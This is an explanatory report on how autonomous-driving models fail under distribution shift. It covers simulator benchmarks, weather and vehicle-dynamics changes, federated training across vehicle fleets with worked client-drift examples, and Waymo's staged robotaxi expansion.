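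This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanied the right action in training but was not the reason for it. If every construction site in the training data has cones, "change lanes when there are cones" fits the data as well as "change lanes when something is in the way", so nothing in training favours the second rule. The shortcut can also cause unnecessary manoeuvres. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would usually be.

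The rule-based expert also gets its information directly from the simulator, and it loses only 1.7%. But Gerstenecker and colleagues extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so its score shows that the routes can be driven but isn't evidence that hand-written rules generalise better. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested the same expert with a vending machine that stuck out into the lane. The machine always left at least 2.32 metres of free road for a car 1.84 metres wide, but the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs.

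### Blocked roads and printed walls

The size of the drop depends heavily on what the new scenario requires. The table gives the average change in the combined score for the four strongest models:

| Category | Example of a familiar route | Changed version | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant objects | Clear road | Construction site beside the road | −4.4% |
| Braking for unfamiliar objects | Pedestrian crosses | Animal crosses | −7.2% |
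| Steering around unfamiliar objects | Standard construction site | Site without its cones | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Clear road | Road completely blocked | −53.6% |

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. CARLA's standard obstacles can always be passed, so the models had no examples of waiting for one to clear. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, even though it received the position of every obstacle. TransFuser++ did best, with a drop of 26.7%. In one example, however, it detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

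A more extreme version blocks the road with a large wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road. The combined score of all four models fell from about 100 to 0, so they never succeeded, though they may have earned partial credit. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and reported a vehicle pictured there.

The photograph cannot explain all of these failures, because no model succeeded with the wall showing plain bricks either. TransFuser++'s lidar also measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 has no camera. These models seem not to have learned the general rule that a car must stop when there is no free space ahead.

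However, unfamiliarity explains only part of the 53.6% drop, because some of the changes also make the task harder. In the pairs for blocked roads, walls and pedestrians walking in the lane, the familiar route has no obstacle, so even a model trained on blocked roads might do somewhat worse on them than on a clear road. Swapping a pedestrian for an animal, or removing the cones from a construction site, is a cleaner test because the car has to do the same thing in both versions.

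Results for a single scenario are also uncertain. With 100 pairs across 17 classes, each class has about six pairs, or about 18 runs on the changed routes with three seeds. If the true success rate were 60% and the runs were independent, random error would be around 12 percentage points. Over all 300 runs it would be around 3 points, which is small compared with most of the overall drops.

### Newer models and attempts to fix the failures

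Newer models score higher on the benchmark but lose about as much in relative terms. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list results for five models that were not in the original study:

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Combined, familiar | Combined, changed | Relative drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 75.2 | 65.5 | 12.9% |
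| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0% |

The combined score drops by 16.4% on average, almost the same as for the original seven. BridgeDrive, the best of the five, fails one in 20 familiar routes and one in four changed routes.

Training on a model's own mistakes has narrowed the gap somewhat. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive in CARLA's standard training scenarios and sometimes had an expert program take over. In some drives, the expert took over after an infraction, and the training data also included what the car should have done just before the infraction. In others, the expert took over when braking could no longer prevent a predicted collision but swerving still could.

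Success on the changed routes rose from 55% to 63%, while success on the familiar ones barely changed, at 80.3% compared with 79.3%. The retrained model slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, which its training routes did not include. This is some evidence that it learned a more general rule. The researchers report that replacing SimLingo's language model with a newer one made little difference in preliminary tests.

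*AutoAgent0* (2026) instead leaves the driving model unchanged and uses a separate detector and fixed rules to check each path the model plans. If no path passes, a vision-language model proposes another manoeuvre, such as braking or reversing, which must pass the same check. This improved the results of three driving models, mainly by preventing collisions. In some of these cases, the vehicle stopped and the system found no way forward, which is safer than a collision but still counts as a failure.

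### Narrowing a gap step by step

A paired test shows whether a change matters but not how large it must be to have an effect. Bulat and colleagues measured this by parking two cars on opposite sides of a CARLA road and narrowing the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. They treated the four narrowest gaps as blocked and ran each model three times at every width.

TFv6 usually drove through gaps wider than about 2.8 metres and stopped at narrower ones. It stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked gap, but also in 8 of the 24 runs where it could have passed. BridgeDrive never stopped, even though it had the best score on the changed Fail2Drive routes. It usually got through cleanly when the gap was at least 2.9 metres, but it also drove into completely closed gaps and in one case pushed a parked car up to 55 metres.

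A car can get a higher driving score by forcing its way through a blocked gap than by stopping, because it is penalised for the collision but completes more of the route. On the blocked gaps, SimLingo forced its way through every time and averaged 52.2, while two other learned models and the expert always stopped and averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. The success rate avoids this problem because a collision always counts as a failure.

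The same experiments show that a simulator does not hold everything else perfectly constant. Five runs with the same gap and random seed produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. Researchers therefore need to repeat runs even when they change only one condition.

### Fog, darkness and other changes in visibility

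Weather is easy to vary gradually in a simulator. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) changed fog density and the height of the sun in steps and measured how well models detected objects. Detection got much worse in dense fog and low light, particularly when other objects partly hid the target. Experiments should vary such conditions together as well as separately. If fog alone lowered the detection rate from 95% to 90% and darkness alone lowered it to 88%, adding the two losses would predict 83% for a foggy night, but the actual rate could be far lower.

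*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) separates the effect of poor visibility from that of an unfamiliar town. A driving model trained on ordinary camera images drove through heavy fog in two CARLA towns, with and without a module that adds information from a thermal camera to the image. The success rates were:

| | Camera only | With thermal information |
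|---|---|---|
| Training town, heavy fog | 52.4% | 96.5% |
| New town, heavy fog | 48.2% | 93.8% |

Moving to the new town lowers performance by 3 to 4 percentage points, while adding thermal information raises it by about 45. The driving model stays the same, so it could evidently already drive these routes when given a clearer image. Perception therefore seems to be the main problem here, unlike with PlanT 2.0. However, the thermal tests took place only in simulation, and a real thermal camera may provide a less useful image.

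Researchers can also add artificial weather to real recordings, as Fang and colleagues did to test their method for adapting a planner during a drive. Under the heaviest fog, adaptation removed an average of 57.6% of the added position error, compared with 26.0% for snow and 24.7% for a change in brightness. The snow and brightness results are similar to those for the move from Boston to Singapore. A method that works well in fog may therefore help much less with other shifts.

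Changing several conditions at once makes the results harder to interpret. Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024), in *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, trained one traffic-sign detector on normal CARLA images and a second on a mixture that included changes in sunlight, fog, rain and the angle of the signs. Precision was 58.3% for the first and 97.5% for the second. But the second detector was trained on 2.7 times as many images, and the test used only four images of each of eight signs. The experiment cannot show which change caused the errors, or how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

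### A lighter car that steers less sharply

A driving model can also fail because the car responds to its commands differently from the one it was trained on. In *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models in the MetaDrive simulator on a car that weighs 1,100 kilograms and whose front wheels turn by up to 40 degrees. They then multiplied the weight and the maximum steering angle each by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5, and tested all 25 combinations for 100 drives each.

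With both values at 0.75, the car weighs 825 kilograms and its wheels turn by at most 30 degrees. If a model commands half of the maximum steering, the wheels turn by 15 degrees instead of 20. In a simple model of a car, the radius of a turn is L / tan δ, where L is the distance between the axles and δ is the wheel angle. With L = 2.8 metres, the radius grows from 7.7 to 10.4 metres. The same engine force also accelerates the lighter car a third faster. In an example with these settings, the standard model, DreamerV3, ran off the road on a route it had completed in the original car.

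This is concept drift, since the same view of the road now requires a different steering command. One remedy is to calculate where the original car would have gone and choose the command that takes the new car there. This worked better for changes in mass than for reduced steering, because no command can turn the wheels past their limit. A car with a wider turning circle therefore needs a different path.

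Li and colleagues' own model chooses where the car should go and leaves the pedals and steering to a separate controller. It was less sensitive to the changes than DreamerV3, and it did even better when its training included imagined drives in cars with different properties. In the original car, its success rate on the roundabout was 70%, compared with 53% for DreamerV3. It had no advantage in the same car on recorded traffic from Pittsburgh, where it reached 77%, DreamerV3 79% and a simple rule-based driver 93%.

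### Whether simulated failures would occur on real roads

In all of these experiments, the simulated conditions may differ from real ones. For example, *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) found that the CARLA simulator's standard heavy rain consisted of thick, dark grey rectangles, while real rain appeared as thin, light grey streaks. A camera model that fails in the simulated rain might cope with real rain, or the reverse.

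Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that their results may not transfer directly to real vehicles. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road, and that many of their scenarios would be too dangerous or expensive to stage with real cars.

"Necessary" is probably too strong, because a model trained on real images could fail in CARLA when the graphics look artificial and still stop for a real wall. The argument is more convincing for PlanT 2.0, which never uses images and so cannot fail because of unrealistic graphics. But PlanT 2.0 learned from CARLA's small set of repeated scenarios, and a fleet's recordings contain many more kinds of obstacle. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that models can learn shortcuts from repetitive data, but much weaker evidence about how often a commercial system would rely on them.

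One way to test the objection is to apply the same disturbance in simulation and on a road. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes more than 740 similar tests, first on a model alone, then on its hardware and finally on a real vehicle. The road tests included mud on the windscreen, raindrops and glare, and the study includes over 48 hours of real driving, recorded across several months. Mud and glare are relatively safe to reproduce, but a full-size wall across a public road is not, so simulation will probably remain the main source of controlled evidence for the most dangerous scenarios.

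## Experiments and theory on training across many vehicles

Customers' cars meet far more kinds of obstacle than CARLA's standard scenarios contain, but most of what they record never reaches a developer. Federated learning trains a copy of the model in each vehicle, so it can use these recordings without collecting them. The vehicles share only what their models have learned, whereas in cooperative perception they share what they observe while driving. Federated learning still cannot learn from cars whose owners decline to take part, and copies trained on different vehicles' data can diverge when that data differs.

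### Federated averaging step by step

The standard method is federated averaging. Wu, Chen and Liang (2026), in *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Pothole Detection via Onboard Event Screening and Federated Temporal Segmentation*, used it to train a pothole detector. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current shared model to some of the vehicles.
2. Each of these vehicles trains its copy for a number of steps. At each step it changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on its own data.
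3. Each vehicle sends its new weights to the server.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each vehicle in proportion to its number of training examples.

If a vehicle with 300 examples returns 0.2 for some weight and a vehicle with 100 examples returns 0.6, the new shared value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Vehicles take several steps per round because sending the model's weights after every step would take up most of their time. Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a version of the image detector YOLOv8 with 68 million weights. At four bytes per weight, the model is about 273 megabytes and takes nearly two minutes to send at 20 megabits a second.

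### Client drift with two vehicles

The extra local steps have a cost, which a model with a single weight w is enough to demonstrate. Suppose two vehicles have equal amounts of data and these losses:

- Vehicle A: ½w², which is lowest at w = 0
- Vehicle B: 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1

The best shared value minimises the sum of the two losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives w + 4(w − 1) = 0, so w = 0.8. This is closer to B's optimum because B's loss rises more steeply.

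With a step size of 0.2, one step takes A from w to w − 0.2w = 0.8w. The same step takes B from w to w − 0.2 × 4(w − 1) = 0.2w + 0.8. If each vehicle takes one step per round, the server's average is 0.5w + 0.4. Training settles at the correct value, 0.8, because this formula leaves it unchanged.

With five steps per round, A returns 0.8⁵w, or about 0.328w. B returns 1 − 0.2⁵(1 − w), which is almost 1 whatever the starting value. The average is about 0.164w + 0.4998, so training settles at w = 0.598. The average loss there is 0.251, compared with 0.200 at the best shared value.

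This pull of each vehicle's local training towards its own data is called client drift. Even if training starts at 0.8, five local steps take A to 0.262 and B to 0.9999, and the server averages them to 0.631. B's steep loss gives it a large influence on the first step, but B soon reaches its own best value and stops, while A keeps moving. Extra rounds do not help, because with five local steps per round the process converges to 0.598. As the number of local steps grows, the result approaches 0.5, halfway between the two vehicles' best values. Smaller steps would help, but training would take longer.

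Vehicles on the road would also take different numbers of steps. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* notes that connection times vary as cars pass between base stations, which can worsen client drift. The example settles at 0.543 if A takes five steps per round and B takes one, and at 0.833 with those numbers swapped. A car that spends the afternoon at a charging station could therefore influence the shared model more than one being driven, even if both have the same amount of data.

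### Ways to limit drift and their costs

One remedy is to penalise each vehicle's model for moving away from the shared model. FedProx, the best-known version, adds (μ/2)(w − w₀)² to each vehicle's loss, where w₀ is the shared value at the start of the round and μ sets the penalty's strength. With μ = 1 and five local steps, the example settles at 0.634 instead of 0.598. The penalty also slows convergence. Each round reduces the distance to the final value to 37% of its previous size, compared with 16% without the penalty. A stronger penalty brings the result closer to 0.8 but limits useful learning as well as drift.

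A method called SCAFFOLD uses correction terms that can completely remove the error in this example. Each vehicle compares the slope of its own loss at the shared value with the fleet's average slope, then adjusts every local step by the difference. At w = 0.8 the slopes are 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, and the average is zero. A subtracts 0.8 from its slope and B adds 0.8, so neither moves, and training settles at 0.8 even with five local steps. But vehicles have to store and send a second set of numbers as large as the model, and a vehicle that seldom takes part will have an outdated correction.

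Clustering replaces the single shared model with one for each group of similar vehicles. If A and B stand for two groups, one model settles at 0 and the other at 1, and both losses fall to zero. But each model is trained on fewer examples, and the server has to detect when a vehicle belongs in a different group. Personal models go further by keeping some weights in each vehicle while the server averages the rest. The personal weights can adapt to one car's camera or usual roads, but they are trained only on that car's data, and a new car has no data to train them on.

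The right remedy depends on why the vehicles differ. If A happens to have driven by day and B by night, both will eventually need a model that handles day and night, and drift is an error. If A and B drive in countries with different traffic laws and the input doesn't identify the country, the best shared value is a compromise that suits neither.

### When movement between servers helps

Vehicle movement complicates training but can also mix the data. *Mobility Accelerates Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a network with two levels of servers. Edge servers, for example at base stations, average the models of the vehicles in their area after every few local training steps. A central server averages the edge servers' models less often.

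When a vehicle crosses into a new edge server's area, it brings its data along, so that server's average reflects a wider mix of examples. But the vehicle may have started training from the previous server's model, which makes its update less suitable for the new one.

Chen and colleagues derived an upper bound on the loss that remains after a given amount of training, for a parked fleet and for a moving one. The comparison depends on where the data differ:

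- If all vehicles have the same distribution, movement makes no difference to the bound.
- If areas differ but the vehicles within each area are alike, movement lowers the bound, which suggests faster learning.
- If vehicles differ but every area has the same overall mix, movement raises the bound. There is nothing to gain from mixing, and the mismatched updates remain.

They also calculated how quickly the data mix when the areas form a ring. With four areas, the share of vehicles that stay in their area from one edge average to the next is also the most that can remain of the difference between an area's mix of classes and the fleet's. After ten edge averages, at most about 35% of the original difference remains if 90% of vehicles stay each time, and about 3% if 70% stay.

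The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each vehicle's loss is smooth and convex, so it has a single valley. The loss of a neural network is not convex.
- Each vehicle carries a fixed dataset and records nothing new during training.
- A vehicle's next area depends only on its current one, and no vehicles enter or leave the network.
- The number of vehicles in each area stays roughly constant.
- Areas differ only in how common each class is, which makes this a case of label shift.
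- Every vehicle completes its training steps and its upload on time.

The fixed dataset may be the most important of these for real fleets. A car that drives from a suburb into the city centre can mix the two areas' data only if it keeps its suburban recordings instead of overwriting them with new ones. The theorem also compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee faster learning in any particular case.

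Chen and colleagues then simulated 32 vehicles and four edge servers on a square of roads. The vehicles moved realistically, but the data came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of things such as animals and ships. Movement raised accuracy from 40.9% to 56.0% in the most skewed setting, and from 74.9% to 80.6% with two classes per edge server. Starting from a model with 60% accuracy, a parked fleet needed 412 central rounds to reach 75%, while a fleet with a top speed of 30 metres a second needed 142. The benefit levelled off above 6 metres a second, or about 22 km/h.

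When the data differed only between vehicles, movement had no visible effect, although the theorem suggests it should slow learning. Chen and colleagues think 32 vehicles were too few to give every area the same mix, so some useful mixing still took place and offset the slowdown.

The simulated vehicles exchanged models with their edge servers every second. At 20 megabits a second, a car could send only about 1% of the YOLOv8 detector in that time, so a fast car might leave an area before finishing its upload. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues discuss found that movement slows training for this reason. The simulation's result is most relevant to small models, such as those that choose a radio beam.

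### Traffic signs with artificially skewed classes

Most experiments on client drift create the differences between vehicles artificially. Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026) did so with two sets of traffic-sign images in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*. The German set has 26,640 images in 43 classes, and the Belgian set has 4,591 training images in 62 classes. They divided each set among 20 simulated vehicles, called clients, only two of which took part in each training round.

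A number called α, the concentration parameter of a Dirichlet distribution, sets how uneven the division is. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, describe the usual procedure. For each class, a program draws a random set of shares that add up to 100%, such as 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% for five clients, and distributes the images accordingly. A large α gives nearly equal shares, while a small α gives most of a class to a few clients. For 20 clients, this procedure has the following effects:

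| α | A class is as concentrated as if this many clients shared it equally | Chance that two random clients together hold under 1% of a class |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 46% |

If Yuca and colleagues followed this procedure, almost half of the sign classes were nearly absent from a typical round at α = 0.1. The two clients in that round then shift the shared model towards the signs they have, and the next two shift it in a different direction.

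Yuca and colleagues compared federated averaging with FedLEx, a method that limits which weights can change. Before the main training, clients train the starting model on their own data and record the square of each weight's total change. The server averages these squares across clients and rescales the averages from 0 to 1. In the main training, clients multiply each weight's update by its rescaled average. If the averages for three weights are 0.04, 0.01 and 0, the first weight gets its full update, the second gets a quarter of its update and the third doesn't change.

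FedLEx was more accurate at every level of skew. At α = 0.1, its advantage averaged 18.66 percentage points on the German signs and 28.75 on the Belgian signs across five runs. Its results also varied less between runs.

These gains are large, but the accuracy test compared FedLEx only with federated averaging, the simplest baseline. It can't show whether FedLEx beats methods that add a penalty or correction terms. FedLEx also gets extra training. Under the listed settings, its first phase makes 150 passes through a client's data, while 100 rounds of the main training would give an average client about 50. Having only two clients per round makes plain averaging unusually unstable, so a carmaker that could reach hundreds of cars in each round might see a much smaller difference.

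The extra information can also reveal which signs a vehicle has encountered. Yuca and colleagues simulated 120 clients with one to four sign classes each and trained a program to predict each client's most common sign from the squared changes. The program was correct 50% to 84% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing. A car whose data consist mainly of animal-crossing signs probably drives in the countryside.

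As a remedy, they split each client's numbers into random-looking parts and sent one part to each of three servers, which computed the average without seeing any client's values. Accuracy stayed about the same. With two clients, the computation took 20.5 seconds when the protection was designed for servers that follow the rules, with only one trying to spy on the data. Protecting against a majority of servers breaking the rules took more than 100 minutes.

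### What an artificial split leaves out

A split by class creates only label shift between clients. Real vehicles also have different cameras and drive in different weather and at different times of day, so the same sign can look different in each vehicle's images. A method that handles missing classes well might not help much when a car's lens is dirty.

Nguyen and colleagues report that training on an artificial split with a fixed α often goes faster and more smoothly than in real deployments, because the split mainly changes class proportions and does not fully reproduce the large differences in how much data clients have or how they join and leave. They recommend natural splits, which keep each user's or vehicle's data together, as the main test, and an artificial split for controlled comparisons.

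Values of α are also hard to compare between papers. *FedGPS* (2025) draws a class mix for each client and multiplies α by each class's overall share. With ten equally common classes and α = 0.1, a client's data are then about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 1.1 classes. Without that multiplication, the figure would be 1.8. *FedGPS* also repeated its tests with several random splits at the same α, which is useful because one split may be much easier than another.

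Researchers sometimes also create change over time artificially. In *STORMGUIDE-FL* (2026), 20 clients receive CIFAR-10 images in order of their first principal component, the combination of pixel values that varies most across the images. The paper calls this concept drift and compares it to seasons and ageing sensors. Strictly, it is closer to covariate shift, because sorting the images does not change their correct labels.

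### Fleets that differ in place, light and weather

*Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* includes a test with a more natural split, which divides Waymo recordings from six US cities among 20 clients. Each client gets three 20-second clips for training and one for validation, so the clients' data differ in streets, light, weather and objects. The test covers four tasks, including object detection in images and in lidar scans.

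Clients that trained only on their own data did worst on every task. This is good evidence for sharing, but each client had only one minute of driving to learn from, and a real car would have far more. The gap between local and federated training would probably shrink as each car's data grew. The best federated method stayed ahead of the others when the number of clients rose to 40 and when only a quarter of the clients took part in each round.

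Cherukuri and colleagues tested three versions of the YOLO detector on KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K, a large set of American dashcam images. The clients in the main comparison differ mostly in how much data they have, although the researchers describe the data as unevenly distributed by class. In BDD100K, the largest client has 66 times as many labelled objects as the smallest, but cars make up 55% of the objects in both. In KITTI, the share of cars ranges from 71% to 73% across clients.

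This may explain why FedProx, the penalty method, made so little difference. If clients have similar mixes of classes and scenes, there is little drift to correct. FedProx raised mean AP by between 0 and 0.5 points over federated averaging, and took 15% to 18% longer in the timings given for the largest client. Each figure comes from a single run, so a gain of half a point could easily be chance.

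In the same study, federated averaging matched or beat training on all the data in one place. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, it scored 87.5%, compared with 81.6% for central training. But the federated models made 30 passes through the data (ten rounds of three) and the central model only ten, so the comparison can't show that federated training is as good, let alone better.

Losing large clients had a clearer effect. Without the two largest BDD100K clients, which hold 75% of the labelled objects, mean AP was 47.8%, compared with 59.1% without the two smallest. In another test, Cherukuri and colleagues divided KITTI equally among 60 clients and got 69.7%. When they gave each client five parts of the data instead of one, so that neighbouring clients' data overlapped, the score rose to 88.1%. Each client then had more data, and the clients' data were more alike, so better local training, lower drift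 or both could explain the rise.

### Training by day, at night and in snow

The most useful part of the study for judging real differences is a test with day and night images from BDD100K. Cherukuri and colleagues trained one group of clients only on day images and another only on night images, then tested both models in both conditions. The table shows mean AP in per cent for YOLOv8 and for Deformable DETR, a detector with a different type of network:

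| | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, trained by day | 62.5 | 51.3 |
| YOLOv8, trained at night | 48.6 | 54.2 |
| Deformable DETR, trained by day | 63.9 | 42.4 |
| Deformable DETR, trained at night | 41.9 | 49.8 |

The day-trained YOLOv8 scores 11.2 points lower on night images than on day images. Most of that loss comes from night images being harder, since even the night-trained model scores only 2.9 points more on them. (The paper's text gives the night-trained model's score as 52.9% instead of 54.2%, which would make the gap smaller still.) On day images, the day-trained model leads by 13.9 points. At least for this detector, day data are therefore a fairly good substitute for night data, but not the reverse. For Deformable DETR, the gap at night is 7.4 points, so the type of network matters too.

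Neither group mixed day and night clients, so the test measures the shift between day and night but not client drift. A test with different weather better addresses whether one shared model is enough. In snow, a YOLOv8 model trained only on snow images scored 63.6%, while one trained on all weather scored 57.9%. Specialised models also led by about 3 points in clear and overcast weather, but in rain the two approaches were equal. Snow makes up about 9% of the images with weather labels, so it probably had little influence on the mixed model.

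This gives some support for clustering vehicles by weather, but Cherukuri and colleagues did not test whether a larger network or longer training would let one model handle every kind of weather. Small differences in the results are weak evidence, because the weather classes vary in size and the researchers ran no repeat trials.

### Potholes recorded by 100 vehicles

To build their pothole detector, Wu and colleagues fitted 100 vehicles with motion sensors and satellite receivers and collected data from ordinary drives. A small program in each vehicle learns the motion typical of smooth driving and picks out unusual jolts. A neural network then labels every point of the recording as normal road, manhole, speed bump or pothole.

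They scored whole events, so a detection counted only if it had the right class and overlapped enough with the real event in time. The F1 score, averaged over classes, was 0.943 with all the data in one place and 0.924 with federated averaging. Real differences between vehicles therefore seem to have lowered the score by about 0.02 at most. For one of the other networks, federated training scored slightly higher than central training (0.839 compared with 0.825), so a difference of this size may be due to chance. The amount of training was unequal here too, but this time the central model was allowed more, with up to 100 passes over the data compared with about 40 for the federated model.

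The small loss is encouraging, but the paper does not state how many vehicles took part in federated training or how the researchers divided the recordings into training and test sets. If the same vehicle or pothole appears in both sets, the scores are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a new car on a new street. The vehicles also send data about the jolts to the server, along with their position, the time and a vehicle identifier. This reduces communication on smooth roads but gives up much of the privacy that is a main reason for using federated learning.

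Accuracy is again a poor measure because most points are normal road. A centrally trained Transformer labelled 97.8% of the points correctly but had an event-level F1 of only 0.26.

### Drift that reaches vehicles at different times

All of these experiments use data that stay the same during training or follow a fixed order. In a real fleet, one car may first drive in snow in November and another in January. Average accuracy across the fleet can hide the effect of such changes. Suppose accuracy is 80% on each of 20 vehicles, then drops to 40% on three of them. The average falls only to 74%, so an alarm set at 70% would not go off.

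In *DriftGuard*, Han, Wu and Varghese (2026) simulated this problem with 20 devices over 30 time steps. At each step, two or three devices began to receive images in a new style, either suddenly or gradually. One of the datasets, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes.

The method divides the model into a part that all devices share and a part specific to each group. Each device reports its recent accuracy and a summary of which parts of the network its images activate, and the server groups devices with similar summaries. If accuracy falls in one group, only that group retrains, and it retrains only its own part of the model. The whole fleet retrains the shared part only when the fleet's average accuracy falls too low.

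The table compares this with other methods on PACS, for two types of network. Computing is the total cost of retraining relative to *DriftGuard*:

| What retrains | Accuracy, convolutional network | Computing | Accuracy, transformer | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, when average accuracy falls | 60% | 3.4 | 59% | 1.7 |
| Only the affected devices | 60% | 3.0 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Only the affected devices, with personal weights | 60% | 2.3 | 55% | 1.3 |
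| The affected group, with a separate model per group | 60% | 2.7 | 49% | 2.4 |
| *DriftGuard* | 60% | 1 | 59% | 1 |

With the convolutional network, every method reached the same accuracy, but *DriftGuard* retrained the whole fleet once, while the method that waits for the average to fall did so 13 times. With the transformer, clustering the vehicles and training a separate model for each group lost 10 points, because each model had to learn from its own group's few images what the other groups' models had already learned.

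*DriftGuard* saved less on real hardware, cutting retraining time by up to 20% on 20 Raspberry Pi computers. A change from photographs to sketches is also more drastic than most changes on a road, and an accuracy of 60% is low for any driving task.

This method requires each device to measure its own accuracy, so a fleet would need correct labels to use it. Those are easy to get for a model that predicts data rates, but a vehicle running a pedestrian detector would have to report indirect signs of error, such as low confidence, which miss the detector's confident mistakes.

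## What deployed robotaxi fleets show

A driverless car cannot detect the mistakes it makes with high confidence, but people often notice them. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and file a recall when they find a safety defect. These records cover driving in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel.

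Waymo is the only robotaxi operator whose record is complete enough to analyse. Operators have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

### Fifteen cities and about 4,000 cars

News reports in August and September 2026 gave different counts of the US cities Waymo served. In July, Quartz (2026) had listed 11 cities with public service and four where only employees could ride. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave 15 in mid-August, probably by counting both groups. On 1 September, Waymo admitted its first public riders in three of the four employee-only cities, and its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) counts 14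 cities. Las Vegas followed on 14 September, bringing the number of US cities with public rides to 15.

The figure was still 15 on 20 October, according to Herger's (2026) blog post *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, which puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. That fits the nearly 3,900 cars in a recall the company filed in June.

### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo opens a city in stages, and each stage can reveal problems that the previous one could not:

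1. **Mapping.** People drive the cars and record the streets. Waymo learns the lanes, kerbs and signs, but nothing yet about how well its software drives there.
2. **Supervised driving.** The software drives, and a specialist can take over. Each takeover marks a situation that the software may have handled badly.
3. **Driverless rides for employees.** Nobody in the car can take over, so the company sees what follows a mistake.
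4. **Rides for invited members of the public.** Riders choose their own destinations, which changes the mix of streets and hours.
5. **Rides for everyone.** Visitors and large events bring further changes in demand.
6. **Expansion.** The cars drive on more streets and new types of road.

In August 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Waymo would start in Germany by mapping streets and testing with specialists at the wheel. In October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five US areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

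The supervised stage, like the expert corrections in DAgger, provides little information about the mistakes that the specialist prevents. The employee stage removes the specialist's protection while the service is still small.

Some of these stages have become shorter. Waymo took its first public riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 but didn't open the service to everyone there until August. San Diego and Tampa went from invited riders to everyone between 1 September and an October announcement by Waymo (2026). The software may now need less local preparation, or the company may have become more confident or had more cars available. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

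An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. An operator that starts with a small domain keeps its cars close to conditions it has already tested. *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) reports that service there began around the Strip. Waymo had visited Las Vegas repeatedly over the years, and had described driving there as similar to driving in cities it already served (Waymo, 2025). The launch is therefore evidence that the whole process works in another city, but not that the cars can manage zero-shot transfer.

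### A new vehicle with different sensors

Waymo is changing its vehicles at the same time. Most of its robotaxis have been Jaguar I-Paces with the fifth generation of its driving system. The newer Ojai, built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, uses the sixth. The sixth-generation system Waymo presented in 2024 had 13 cameras and four lidars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars on the Jaguar. Both had six radars.

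Lidar detectors trained on one sensor often do badly with another, so the new sensors could cause a large covariate shift. Waymo can reduce it by collecting data with them and retraining before it removes the specialist. In July, Waymo was still at the supervised stage with another vehicle that uses the same sixth-generation system, the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reports that about 300 Ojais were in commercial service when Waymo opened the vehicle to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The Ojai and the Jaguar drive the same streets in the same weather in these cities, so comparing their crash rates would isolate the effect of the vehicle fairly well. Las Vegas is less useful because the city and the vehicle changed together. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, describes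 the fleet there as the first to consist mainly of Ojais.

Even in the three shared cities, an answer would take time. Waymo's cars each drive very roughly 13,000 miles per quarter, so 300 Ojais would cover about 4 million miles in a quarter. At the fleet's usual rate, they would have only two or three injury crashes in that distance.

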